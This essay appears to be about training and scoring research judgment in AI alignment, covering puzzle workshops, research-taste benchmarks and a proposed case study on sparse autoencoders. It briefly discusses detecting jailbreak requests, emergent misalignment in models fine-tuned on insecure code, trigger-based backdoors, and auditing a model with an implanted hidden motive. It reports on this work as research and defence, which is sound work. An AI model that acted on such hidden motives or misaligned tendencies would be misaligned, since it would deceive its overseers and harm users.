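Christiano returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in August 2026. ARC now tries to find mechanistic explanations of why neural networks behave as they do, and to use them to predict how a network will behave in new situations. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives this work about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' own labour obsolete. ARC also has a new public contest to find better ways to estimate the outputs of randomly generated neural networks. The organisers can measure an estimate's accuracy, so they shouldn't need to make as many fuzzy decisions as ELK required. But the contest is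 much narrower than ELK, and entrants don't have to decide what is worth estimating.

### Physics puzzles and a planning game

Raymond Arnold, who works on the discussion site LessWrong and posts there as Raemon, took almost the opposite approach to ARC. He began with problems that have clear answers and little to do with alignment, hoping people would learn something general about how they think.

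*Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023) describes the first version. Learners work on puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of questions that need little mathematics, and take as long as they like until they are 95% sure of an answer. They then check it and ask how they could have solved the puzzle better. Arnold considers this reflection more important than getting the answer right. Over a longer period, learners also ask whether their puzzle-solving and their real work are improving.

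Arnold also proposed a serious test in which many people would practise on several very different kinds of problem, in random order, over a few months. If the practice taught something general, people who met a given problem late in the programme should do better on it than people who met it early. About two years later, Arnold said that only parts of this had happened. The main product was six workshops on planning, with about four people in each.

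Nine people came to the first workshop, and two dropped out. According to *"Fractal Strategy" workshop report* (2024), participants would have paid about $800 on average. They rated the workshop 5.5 out of 7, where 4 meant about as worthwhile as what they would otherwise have done. Arnold had hoped to improve their plans, but nobody made a major change to a long-term plan. Six months later the average valuation had risen to $1,100, although some people said the workshop hadn't turned out to be valuable. These figures measure satisfaction, and there is reason not to rely on that, because the engineering students misjudged which lessons had taught them more.

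One exercise used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. Players normally experiment as they go, but Arnold asked participants to write a complete plan before making a move and to give the probability that each step would work.

Three fairly junior alignment researchers did the exercise separately. Each decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and then put the chance that it was true at about 70%. The plan failed. Each of them found another doubtful assumption, gave it about 70%, and failed again, and then did the same a third time. One of them lowered one estimate to 60%. If the estimates had been right and the attempts independent, the chance of nine failures would have been

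0.3⁸ × 0.4 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 38,000. The attempts weren't really independent, because someone who misunderstands a level may make the same sort of mistake three times. Puzzle designers also plant false leads, so people may be less overconfident about ordinary plans. And a later group, which included more experienced people, seemed to do better. One member solved the level on the first try, and another failed but had given a suitably low probability.

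Still, the mistake is easy to recognise. A researcher who has spent months on a method may feel that some assumption must be true because otherwise they would have no way forward. The exercise exposes this within an hour. After three levels, a research lead at a later workshop noticed that they kept ruling out options too quickly because they were sure they knew how the game worked.

It is much less clear that people then make better research plans. In *Exercise*, the instructions for the game, Arnold hopes the game will help newcomers think about problems with terrible feedback instead of drifting toward topics where results come quickly, but adds that nobody knows whether the skill will transfer. A sceptical reader, questioning a workshop attendee, suggested the reasonable test of whether the techniques helped people with a large problem they had already been stuck on for some time.

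Critics of the original proposal objected mainly that young sciences need people who can find the right question, which ready-made puzzles don't require, and that practice on solved or trivial problems probably helps only with similar problems. Arnold agreed that physics puzzles were inadequate and said the project would be a failure if it hadn't produced much better exercises within six months. But Arnold argued that people can learn to invent feedback for vague problems, and that without such training they would drift toward easily measured work anyway.

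The critics have the stronger case so far, given the research on transfer. If many people don't connect the story of the general's fortress to the tumour problem a few minutes later, they are unlikely to connect a puzzle game to a research agenda without help. Arnold's later workshops tried to provide that help by moving from puzzles to participants' own plans and then to their daily work. A more pessimistic colleague of Arnold's believed that people mostly either have the deep habits of thought that alignment research needs or don't, and that even a lot of teaching makes little difference. Neither had enough data to show who was right.

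### Exercises in university courses

Some university courses now include exercises that could serve as hard cases with small changes. Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), a seminar on AI safety and alignment, bases 35% of the grade on debates about research papers. One student presents a paper, two defend it in the role of reviewers who want to accept it, and two criticise it. The critics must be specific, so if they find the experiments unconvincing, they have to name the one that is missing. The defenders may answer by pointing to a section of the paper or designing a further experiment.

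This requirement gives students practice at something close to research judgment. It also suits a small field, because the papers already exist and the students supply most of the discussion. Before the debate, the rest of the class read the paper, write down what they liked and disliked, and score it on a reviewer's scale from 1 to 10. They score it again afterwards, and the instructors show them the results of both rounds.

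The scores show whether the debate changed people's minds, but a class can become more confident in a paper because its defenders were good speakers. To check whether the class moved toward the right judgment, instructors could choose papers that other researchers have since tried to replicate, and reveal the results after the second vote. They would also have to assign papers the students hadn't heard about, or some would already know the results.

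*Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes a spring 2026 introductory AI course that opened with *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game about an AI that makes paperclips. Students played the game, recorded their progress in a shared spreadsheet, and wrote two or three pages connecting it to five sets of ideas from alignment. One was specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but misses their purpose.

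This assignment is probably a good introduction to the vocabulary, since students will have pursued paperclips themselves before they read about an AI doing so. But the prompts name each concept in advance, so students don't have to notice that it applies. A later assignment could describe an unfamiliar system that is going wrong, without naming the concepts, and ask students what they would investigate first.

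## Can research judgment be scored?

The people who ran these exercises had no established test of research judgment to give participants before and after. Since 2025, researchers have built several such tests, mostly to measure how well AI systems do research, but people could take most of them too. The tests differ mainly in their answer keys, so a trainee's score would mean different things on different tests.

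| Answer key | What a trainee would do | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Realized results | Say which of two ideas worked better | They can predict which method wins on a benchmark |
| Efficiency | Plan experiments on a fixed problem until the computing time runs out | They learn more from each hour of computing |
| Forecasts of their own experiments | Propose experiments, estimate how each will turn out, and rank them | They know what to expect from their ideas and which to run first |
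| Agreement with people | Judge proposals or write them | They think as experienced researchers do, or as the field later did |

### Picking the idea that worked

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of ideas from conference papers that had tested both. A pair might be two methods of jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules), and the question is which succeeded more often. The papers report the results, so the answer doesn't depend on opinion. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. They then compared this system with 25 language processing researchers on 45 newer pairs. Five of the researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority vote counted as the experts' answer.

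The system chose correctly 64.4% of the time and the experts 48.9%, about the same as tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues also picked out the highest scorer of the five experts on each topic. Together they reached 60%, but that doesn't show that a few experts have the skill. Each topic had about nine pairs, and if five people tossed coins on nine pairs, the best of them would average about 69%.

With only 45 pairs, the experts' true rate could be from about 35% to 63%, and the gap between them and the system is seven pairs. Even 63% would be modest for people who had published 19 papers on average. The experts also often misjudged pairs in which the more mathematical idea had done worse.

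The result is discouraging about expertise but more encouraging about training. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance on the full set of 1,585 test pairs before its training, and got 77% right afterwards. Wen and colleagues checked whether the system was using shortcuts, such as favouring newer or longer ideas, and found only a slight preference for long ones. So there must be valid cues to which idea will work, which is Kahneman and Klein's first condition for skilled intuition. The experts apparently hadn't learned these cues, perhaps because no researcher sees thousands of matched pairs with their outcomes. A few dozen cases may not be enough to teach a person what the model learned from 6,000.

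A model can predict research success well and still be of little use for teaching judgment. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a much smaller model trained on a similar task. It picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training, but a version that also explained its choices was right 71.4% of the time. The team searched papers for explanations of why one idea had beaten another, and ended up with them for 170 of its 10,619 training pairs. An answer key containing only results would usually show trainees that they were wrong but not why, and the written law exercises and ShadowBox both relied on reasons.

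A test of this kind is easy to mark but has to be long. It would need about 190 pairs, or 29 hours at the experts' pace, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing. A higher score doesn't always mean a better idea, as the apparent cure for emergent misalignment showed.

### Getting further on the same computing time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well people and AI systems plan a series of experiments. The test taker describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI system writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Everyone uses the same AI system, so weak programmers aren't at a disadvantage. The test taker reads the report and describes the next experiment, continuing until they have used 40 hours on one graphics processor or five days have passed.

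The score is called the compute multiplier. Suppose the best expert on a task needs all 40 hours to reach a final result that a model reaches after 20. Then

compute multiplier = 40 / 20 = 2

By this measure, the model has twice the expert's taste. If the model finishes behind the expert, the comparison uses the model's final result instead. If the expert passed that result after 10 hours, the model's multiplier would be 10/40, or 0.25.

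Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, which included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each got paid time to read about the field first. The best human attempt on each task became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, averaged 2.3 times that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because a model's multiple of the standard can vary enormously from task to task. Original ideas didn't explain the result. Another AI model found no component that was new to the literature in the 540 final model submissions it examined, or in the experts' submissions.

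The strongest people were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. In their first experiment, they measured how much the score varied across repeats of the same run, and later they ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated a run. People also tended to change one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs and so rarely abandoned an idea partway through. A teacher could turn the first difference into a short case by showing learners a small improvement from a single run and asking what they would do next.

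*TasteVal* normally gives the test taker a clear score to aim for, which alignment researchers often don't have. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore hid the scoring rule on four tasks and tested two older models. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. No person took this version, so people's scores might have fallen just as much. Testing people on it would be well worth doing, because deciding what to measure is a large part of alignment research.

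For trainees, *TasteVal* is probably the most realistic of these tests, but it is very expensive. An average human run cost $9,123, mostly pay at $119 an hour, which suggests about 75 hours of work. The average for Opus 5.5 was $282. To test 100 trainees once before a course and once after it would cost

200 × $9,123 ≈ $1.8 million

Even then, each trainee would do only one task each time, which is weak evidence about a person when results vary so much between tasks. A programme would also have to write its own tasks, because Jaffe and Sherburn keep theirs private so that models can't train on them.

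Testing a single step, such as picking which experiment to run next, takes fewer resources. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent draft 15 possible next steps at a time and used the same underlying model to choose one. With this guidance, the agent needed about 15 hours to match what it had achieved in 24 hours by choosing at random. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, its final score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing. Even running all 15 candidates every time and keeping the one that did best in validation raised the score only to 0.748. In this setting, good choices saved a lot of time but made a fairly small difference to the final result, partly because the same model had written all the options.

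### Forecasting one's own experiments

Unlike the tests so far, in which someone else supplies the problem, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six AI models seven recent papers on language processing and let them decide what to investigate. For each paper, an agent proposed five small experiments. It stated in advance what result would count as positive, gave the probability of getting it, and ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. Other AI systems then tried to run all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged how valuable each one was.

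In 38% of cases, the agents' first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But Kanke found no evidence that the first choice was a better guide than the experiment the agent had written down first. The difference was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. The agents usually wrote down an obvious experiment first, then ranked the experiments largely in the order they had written them. A teacher who uses this format with people should shuffle the list before asking for a ranking.

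Their forecasts were somewhat better. On a version of the Brier score where always answering 50% gives 0.25, the agents averaged 0.192, and a forecaster who knew only how often such experiments succeed would have averaged 0.240. However, a fresh copy of the same model did about as well when it saw only the paper and the five plans, so the agents' own reading and searching hadn't measurably improved their forecasts.

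Scoring trainees by how many of their experiments come out positive would be a mistake, because they could raise their success rate just by setting lower thresholds. On one paper, four AI agents tested the same hypothesis, and the AI reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points and got it, but the fourth had required 8 and didn't. More generally, two OpenAI models set stricter thresholds and met them in 25% of their sound experiments, while two Claude models met theirs in 52%. It would be better to score the probability that trainees gave.

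Some forecast error is unavoidable because results vary by chance. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each to measure this variation, then estimated the smallest average error any forecaster could achieve. The models they tested had closed about half the gap between that limit and the error from simply guessing that the next score will equal the last one. Without a similar limit, trainees could lose marks for errors caused by chance.

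AI models made every value judgment in *rTaste* after seeing the results. No person took part, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. The method could still suit people well, because one agent's five experiments cost about $15 on average to propose and run. At that price, a programme could run all of a trainee's ideas, including those the trainee would have dropped, as long as each fits into 45 minutes on one processor.

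### Agreement with experienced researchers

Often nobody can run the experiment in time, so the best available answer key is the judgment of experienced people. Baig and colleagues tried to make such a key for *TASTE*. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Discussion alone didn't bring their opinions closer. Afterwards, they agreed with people outside the discussion 49% of the time, no more than before. Agreement reached 68% only for strongly held preferences, based on 65 comparisons.

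For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They put agreement among researchers at 77% on the remaining 92 pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance.

This filtering makes the answer key more trustworthy but removes the hard cases, because a pair stays in only if somebody found the choice clear. A trainee's score would mostly measure whether they can recognise a weak proposal. That is useful to know about a newcomer, but choosing between two plausible proposals is harder. An answer key made of experts' preferences also can't show that anybody, human or AI, judges better than the experts.

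The recorded discussions suggest which disagreements teaching could reduce. Misreading the proposal accounted for 17% of them and not knowing about earlier work for 9%, and a teacher can correct both. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and an experiment might settle these disagreements. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, and both sides may have been reasonable.

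Other studies also find weak agreement among judges of research ideas. In the study by Wen and colleagues, each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) had reviewers score 70 one-page research proposals by students, and a single reviewer's scores correlated at only 0.58 with the panel's average. A mentor who rates thirty ideas in an afternoon, as Olah suggests, therefore gives a lot of feedback, but it is not very consistent.

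Chen and colleagues also found that reviewers ranked undergraduates' proposals above graduate students' on the same questions. The groups may have differed in other ways, but this is odd if the rankings measure research judgment. A week of revision raised the average rating by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. Teams that worked with AI did about as well as teams that didn't, though the two kinds of team mostly answered different questions.

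Marking by an AI model has drawbacks. GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the panel's average than a typical human reviewer's were, but the model was worse at ranking the proposals. It also gave higher scores to AI-assisted proposals, while the human panel showed no preference for them.

*Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* analyses how 393 applicants to the summer 2026 round of MATS, an alignment research programme, did on a test of research taste. The applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction, and mentors later ranked the people they wanted to work with. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them. If you picked one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the ranked one would have the higher test score about 63% of the time.

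The applicants' overall application score predicted the mentors' rankings about as well as the taste score did. The two scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03), so the taste test may measure something the rest of the application misses. But mentors could apparently see the taste results, which may have influenced their rankings, and those rankings don't measure the quality of later research. Most worryingly, the 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the top group's 64.4, so a take-home test may measure how well people use AI.

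### Matching what the field did next

A teacher can also wait a year or two and compare proposals with what other researchers went on to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. It set the human level by comparing the 2026 papers with one another. The agents reached about 26% of that level in matching the literature the papers cited and 18% in matching the papers' ideas. Most of the six models were small or cheap, so these figures don't show what the strongest AI systems can do.

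This answer key probably measures conformity more than quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas but got the worst ratings from reviewers who weren't told who wrote what. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, yet the reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness and contribution. Zhong and colleagues point out in the measure's defence that reviewers expected less success from AI proposals that resembled no human paper. But reviewers expected slightly more success from human papers that resembled no AI proposal. The ratings also weren't really blind, because reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written.

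It would be an even worse test for one person. By Zhong and colleagues' measure, the 2026 papers matched only about 11 to 14% of one another's ideas, so a trainee with an excellent idea would probably not match any of them.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, trained a model to write proposals that resemble later papers. Experts compared 60 of its proposals with proposals based on published papers and preferred each kind 25 times, with 10 ties. Aiming at the field's next steps evidently doesn't have to produce bad proposals. But scoring proposals by their resemblance to later papers would still penalise someone who saw a neglected problem before others did.

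### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) provide the most direct check on expert opinion in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or an AI system, without saying which. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with ratings the same ideas had received before anyone tried them.

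| Average overall score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas from people (19) | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Ideas from AI (24) | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI system's ideas lost about two points and the human ideas about 0.6. The difference between these drops was statistically significant, but the human ideas' remaining lead was not. For most measures, an idea's early rating correlated only weakly with its later one. The AI ideas rated most exciting at first tended to get lower excitement ratings later.

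Different people reviewed the ideas and the finished projects, so some of the weak correlation reflects disagreement between reviewers. The later scores may also depend on how well someone did the work. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the study is weak evidence about the ideas that current systems produce. The weak correlation is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use expert ratings as an answer key. Trainees scored against the panel's ratings would have learned to prefer the AI's ideas, which turned out to be no better. A programme should use actual results where it can get them, and treat expert ratings of untested ideas as opinions to discuss.

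### Choosing problems, and training people alongside AI

*TastyBench* divides research taste into strategic taste, choosing which project to pursue, and tactical taste, choosing how to pursue it. The tests with the most reliable answer keys, those by Wen and colleagues and by Jaffe and Sherburn, measure only tactical taste. In *rTaste*, the agents choose their own questions, but a 45-minute experiment inspired by someone else's paper is far from a research programme. *TastyBench* scored the choice of project by how quickly papers gain citations, a measure its creators suspect is flawed.

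None of these tests scores a researcher's choice of problem by what solving it achieved. That would take years, and nobody would know what the researcher could have achieved on a different problem. The tests also don't measure whether a researcher notices something no one had asked about, as Betley did after asking the insecure-code model about its values. They don't measure how well researchers decide when to give up a project, or how well they judge whether a finding about today's models will hold for much more capable ones.

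AI already does well on much of what the tests can measure. Opus 5.5 beat the best expert attempts in *TasteVal* at about a thirtieth of the cost, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025. Training people mainly to get the highest score on a well-defined task therefore makes little sense. Hard cases would be more useful if they focused on choosing a problem, deciding what to measure, and judging whether a surprising result is real.

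Nobody has shown that people choose research problems better than AI does, and their lead in *TASTE* comes from a test that counts their own preferences as the right answers. A stronger argument for training people is that they still make the decisions. Kanke cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence in early 2026 that four leading AI companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas or budgets. That may have changed, but whoever approves an AI system's research plan has to be able to notice when the plan would measure the wrong thing. In alignment, people also have reason to check the system's advice about which safety work matters, because they may not yet know whether the system is aligned.

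People may need practice with small choices before they can make large ones well. If judgment about which problems to work on comes from years of choosing experiments, a field that leaves those choices to AI could end up with fewer people able to supervise the AI. Trainees could keep practising by choosing an experiment themselves, comparing their choice with an AI system's, and explaining any difference before they see the result.

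## How would a hard case for alignment researchers be built?

The history of sparse autoencoders, a method of reading a language model's internal activity, would make a good hard case. From 2023 to 2025, researchers had to decide how much effort to put into the method when nobody could say how well it worked.

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A single number is hard to interpret, because it usually responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary:

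activation ≈ constant + strength₁ × pattern₁ + strength₂ × pattern₂ + …

Training rewards the SAE for reproducing the activation accurately and penalises it for using many patterns at once. Researchers hope that each pattern, or feature, will match one concept, such as deception or a security flaw. But nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to compare the features with.

The case has three decision points: choosing a project, checking a result, and changing direction. At each one, learners read only what researchers could have known at the time. They choose what to do, give their reasons, write down a probability, and then find out what happened.

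### First decision: choosing a project

The case is set in the summer of 2024, and the learner leads a small team that has already invested heavily in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The teacher hands out two documents. One is Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from October 2023, which reports success on a small model and describes the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science".

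The other is an extract from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, scam emails and deception. When they amplified the scam email feature, the model wrote a scam email, which its training normally prevents.

The extract must also include the limitations reported in the paper. Templeton and colleagues had no principled way to evaluate their features, and compared them with simpler methods in only a few case studies. Roughly 65% of the about 34 million features in their largest SAE never became active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). If the case writer left these limitations out, learners would be judging a less careful version of the paper than the one researchers read.

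The team has six months to train a larger SAE, fix a known flaw such as the inactive features, or test whether SAEs help with a practical task. Each choice is defensible. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably still missing most of the model's features, which favours a larger SAE, but a practical test might show the whole effort is misdirected.

Once the learner has chosen a project, the teacher describes an experiment. A team will train two detectors of harmful requests, then test them on requests disguised with unfamiliar jailbreaks. One detector is a linear probe, which gives every number in the activation a weight. The other uses only a few SAE features. The teacher asks how likely the SAE detector is to do at least as well as the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. The learner has to choose a project before hearing this question, because it would reveal that somebody thought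 a practical test was worth running.

The teacher then reveals the results that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. They had thought the SAE detector might do better on new jailbreaks, because using a few meaningful features should leave less room for accidental patterns. Instead, the linear probe scored 0.999, where 1 means it ranks every harmful request above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. A detector with about 20 SAE features worked well on familiar kinds of request but did distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

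SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. The team looked at which SAE features separated the two sets of requests and noticed that only the harmless set contained questions. A detector could have scored well just by looking for question marks. The team corrected this before the comparison, so the linear probe's excellent score partly depended on an SAE.

Learners should see what the team expected alongside what it found. Someone who gave the SAE detector a 70% chance of working will then know that specialists made the same mistake, and can ask which assumption misled them.

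### Second decision: checking a good result

The next document, from a separate project, is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they used one part of the data to pick the best of several standard methods and another part to test it. Then they added SAE probes to the options and repeated the procedure. With plenty of data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs also gave no overall advantage when the data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

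The learner next reads about a more promising result. All the earlier probes had used only the activation at the last token of each text. When the team let the SAE probes use features from the whole text, their win rate against the standard methods rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The learner can run one more experiment before writing this up, and is asked which one they would choose and what each possible result would mean.

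A weak answer might read:

> The win rate went up almost ninefold, which is too much to be chance. SAEs obviously work better when they can see the whole text. I would repeat the experiment on a second language model to make sure the result generalises. If the win rate is still around 20%, I would recommend SAE probes for long texts.

A strong answer might read:

> The SAE probes now use the whole text, but the standard methods still use only the last token. The extra text could explain the improvement even if SAEs add nothing. I would give a standard probe the whole text too. If the SAE win rate drops back to about 2%, the extra text was probably the reason. If it stays near 20%, the features are probably contributing something. If it lands in between, I would want to know how large the wins are. I would save the second model for later, because testing it now would repeat the same unfair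 comparison.

A learner who gives the weak answer suggests repeating the experiment on another model, which is often a good idea, but hasn't asked what else changed along with the result.

The teacher then tells both learners that the team built a standard probe that could use the whole text, and asks how likely it is that the SAE win rate stayed above 10%. It fell to 8.7%, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, in which the researchers say they were "initially tricked" by promising results more than once. If the first learner had said 85% and the second 40%, their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be

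(0.85 − 0)² + (0.15 − 1)² = 1.445

(0.40 − 0)² + (0.60 − 1)² = 0.32

The teacher should mark the reasoning separately. The result was close to the 10% line, so the second learner could reasonably have said 60% and scored worse with the same good analysis.

### Third decision: changing direction

The case then moves to spring 2025, when the learner has the results of both projects, a list of known flaws in SAEs, and a few successes, such as the discovery of the missing questions. The learner has to decide whether a team that specialises in SAEs should spend the next year improving them, move to other work but keep them as a tool, or drop them. The learner also has to say what evidence would change their mind, and how likely it is that a leading AI company will describe SAEs as valuable in its safety work by mid-2026.

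Smith and colleagues gave research on SAEs a lower priority but kept using them as a tool. They based this on their own experiment, on other teams' reports of failures on practical tasks, and on the reasoning that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find good uses for them. By December 2025, the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models and was choosing problems on which it could measure progress, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

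Some later evidence supports the team's doubts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built SAEs with part of the network fixed at random values or kept close to them. These scored 0.87 on a standard test of how interpretable the features are, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, and did about as well as normal SAEs on two other tests. On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs found only 7 to 9% of those features, while still accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore do well on the usual measures without finding what researchers hope to find.

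Even so, the prediction came true. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called SAEs "a valuable tool" for studying safety-related behaviour, although they remained unwieldy on long transcripts. A learner who had concluded from the failed detectors that SAEs were useless would have given the prediction too low a probability, while one who expected SAEs to reveal the model's true concepts would have been right for a poor reason.

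Newer methods may matter more than either view of SAEs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns activations into readable text. In a test on a model with an implanted hidden motive, an auditor using this method found the motive 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for an auditor with other interpretability tools but not this one.

### The answer key

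The key for the case combines the results that settle each prediction with the points a marker should look for.

| Decision | Result that settles the prediction | Points a good analysis notices |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a project | The linear probe did better on new jailbreaks | Lower training error doesn't show that features match concepts. A practical test needs a strong simple rival, and one task covers only one use of SAEs. |
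| Checking a good result | The win rate fell to 8.7% | The SAE probes had more text to work with. The rate was still above 2.2%, and the new standard probe also learned which tokens to use, so the test changed more than access to the text. |
| Changing direction | Anthropic called SAEs valuable in June 2026 | Several separate failures count for more than one. A poor detector may still suggest useful hypotheses. Anthropic helped develop SAEs, so it may judge them generously. |

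A marker also needs to judge whether learners claim more than the evidence supports. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and drew up a scale that would work well for this. A few texts that activate a feature are weak evidence for labelling it "deception". The evidence is moderate if the label predicts which unseen texts will activate the feature, and stronger if it also distinguishes the feature from similar ones. Showing that the model uses the feature takes different evidence, because changing a feature can alter an answer by a route the model doesn't normally use.

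The key should leave some questions open. Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to remove bias from a classifier, argued with Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, about what the failed detectors showed. Marks thought that even a perfect SAE might not produce better detectors, because a detector limited to a few concepts won't necessarily work better on new data. Nanda replied that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggested the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. Smith and colleagues say they can't tell whether their SAEs were poor or whether harmful intent isn't made up of a few concepts. Marks's objection is good, but it doesn't explain why SAEs also failed on other kinds of task.

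Experts also disagree about whether to keep working on SAEs. In agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a researcher calls dismissing them "an overcorrection". A learner can take either side and get full marks if they name evidence that would change their mind.

### A shorter case from emergent misalignment

Before publishing its work on insecure code, Betley's team asked researchers to judge how surprising each result on a long list would be, with the real results mixed in among other possible ones. According to Evans's summary, which Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) reproduces, the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans especially surprised them. Evans told 80,000 Hours that it was a "little survey", so it doesn't give a precise benchmark, but it is a rare record of what researchers thought before they knew the answer.

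A teacher could turn this into a twenty-minute case. Learners read a page about the training on insecure code, then give a probability for each of these statements:

| Possible result | What happened |
|---|---|
| The model gives misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code | True, for 20% of answers to selected questions |
| It also does so if the user in the training examples wants the code for a class | False |
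| If training includes insecure code only after a trigger, the model is misaligned without the trigger too | False |
| The effect appears only in models already trained on human preferences | False |
| Training on number sequences with sinister associations can also cause misalignment | True |

Every item comes from a real experiment. An invented result could measure surprise, but the teacher couldn't score a learner's probability for it without knowing whether it was true. The list also mixes true and false statements, so learners can't do well by calling everything likely.

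In the second part of the case, researchers have to explain the pattern. To answer well, they need to notice that the same code had different effects depending on why the user seemed to want it. They might also suggest, as Evans (2025) does in *Emergent Misalignment*, that training encouraged malicious behaviour in code while nothing kept the model aligned elsewhere.

The strength of emergent misalignment is still disputed. A reader of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* pointed out that in attempts with one family of open models, only about 4 to 6% of answers were misaligned, and argued that the most striking figures depended on hand-picked questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. Learners could therefore decide what they would measure before they see any rates.

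### Choosing episodes and hiding the ending

A case writer should look for episodes that meet four conditions:

1. Documents from the time show what the researchers knew.
2. Informed people disagreed about what to do, or expected the wrong result.
3. A later result settles at least one prediction.
4. Learners can read the necessary background in about an hour.

Case writers should choose an episode for the decision it involved rather than for how it turned out. A collection should include episodes in which the fashionable method kept working and episodes in which an extra check changed nothing.

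Hiding the outcome is harder. Carter Racing disguises a space shuttle as a racing car, but an SAE case needs so much technical detail that an interpretability researcher would recognise it under any name. The case writer can instead ask about less well-known numbers. Many people know that SAEs disappointed researchers, but far fewer will remember the 8.7% figure. The teacher should also ask learners at the start what they already know, and exclude predictions from anyone who already knows the outcome.

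The safest method is to write the case before there is an outcome. A team about to run an experiment could give the case writer its plan, the options it rejected and its forecast. Learners would make their predictions while the experiment was running. Nobody could look up the answer, and hindsight bias couldn't affect how the writer presents the evidence. Some of these cases would have dull outcomes, which are common in research.

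### When to retire a case

A case stops working as a prediction exercise when too many learners know how it ends. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* has retold the rise and fall of SAEs for a general audience, so the first and third decisions would probably suit newcomers better than specialists. A programme might set a limit in advance, such as one learner in five knowing the ending, and use the case as a worked example once that limit is passed.

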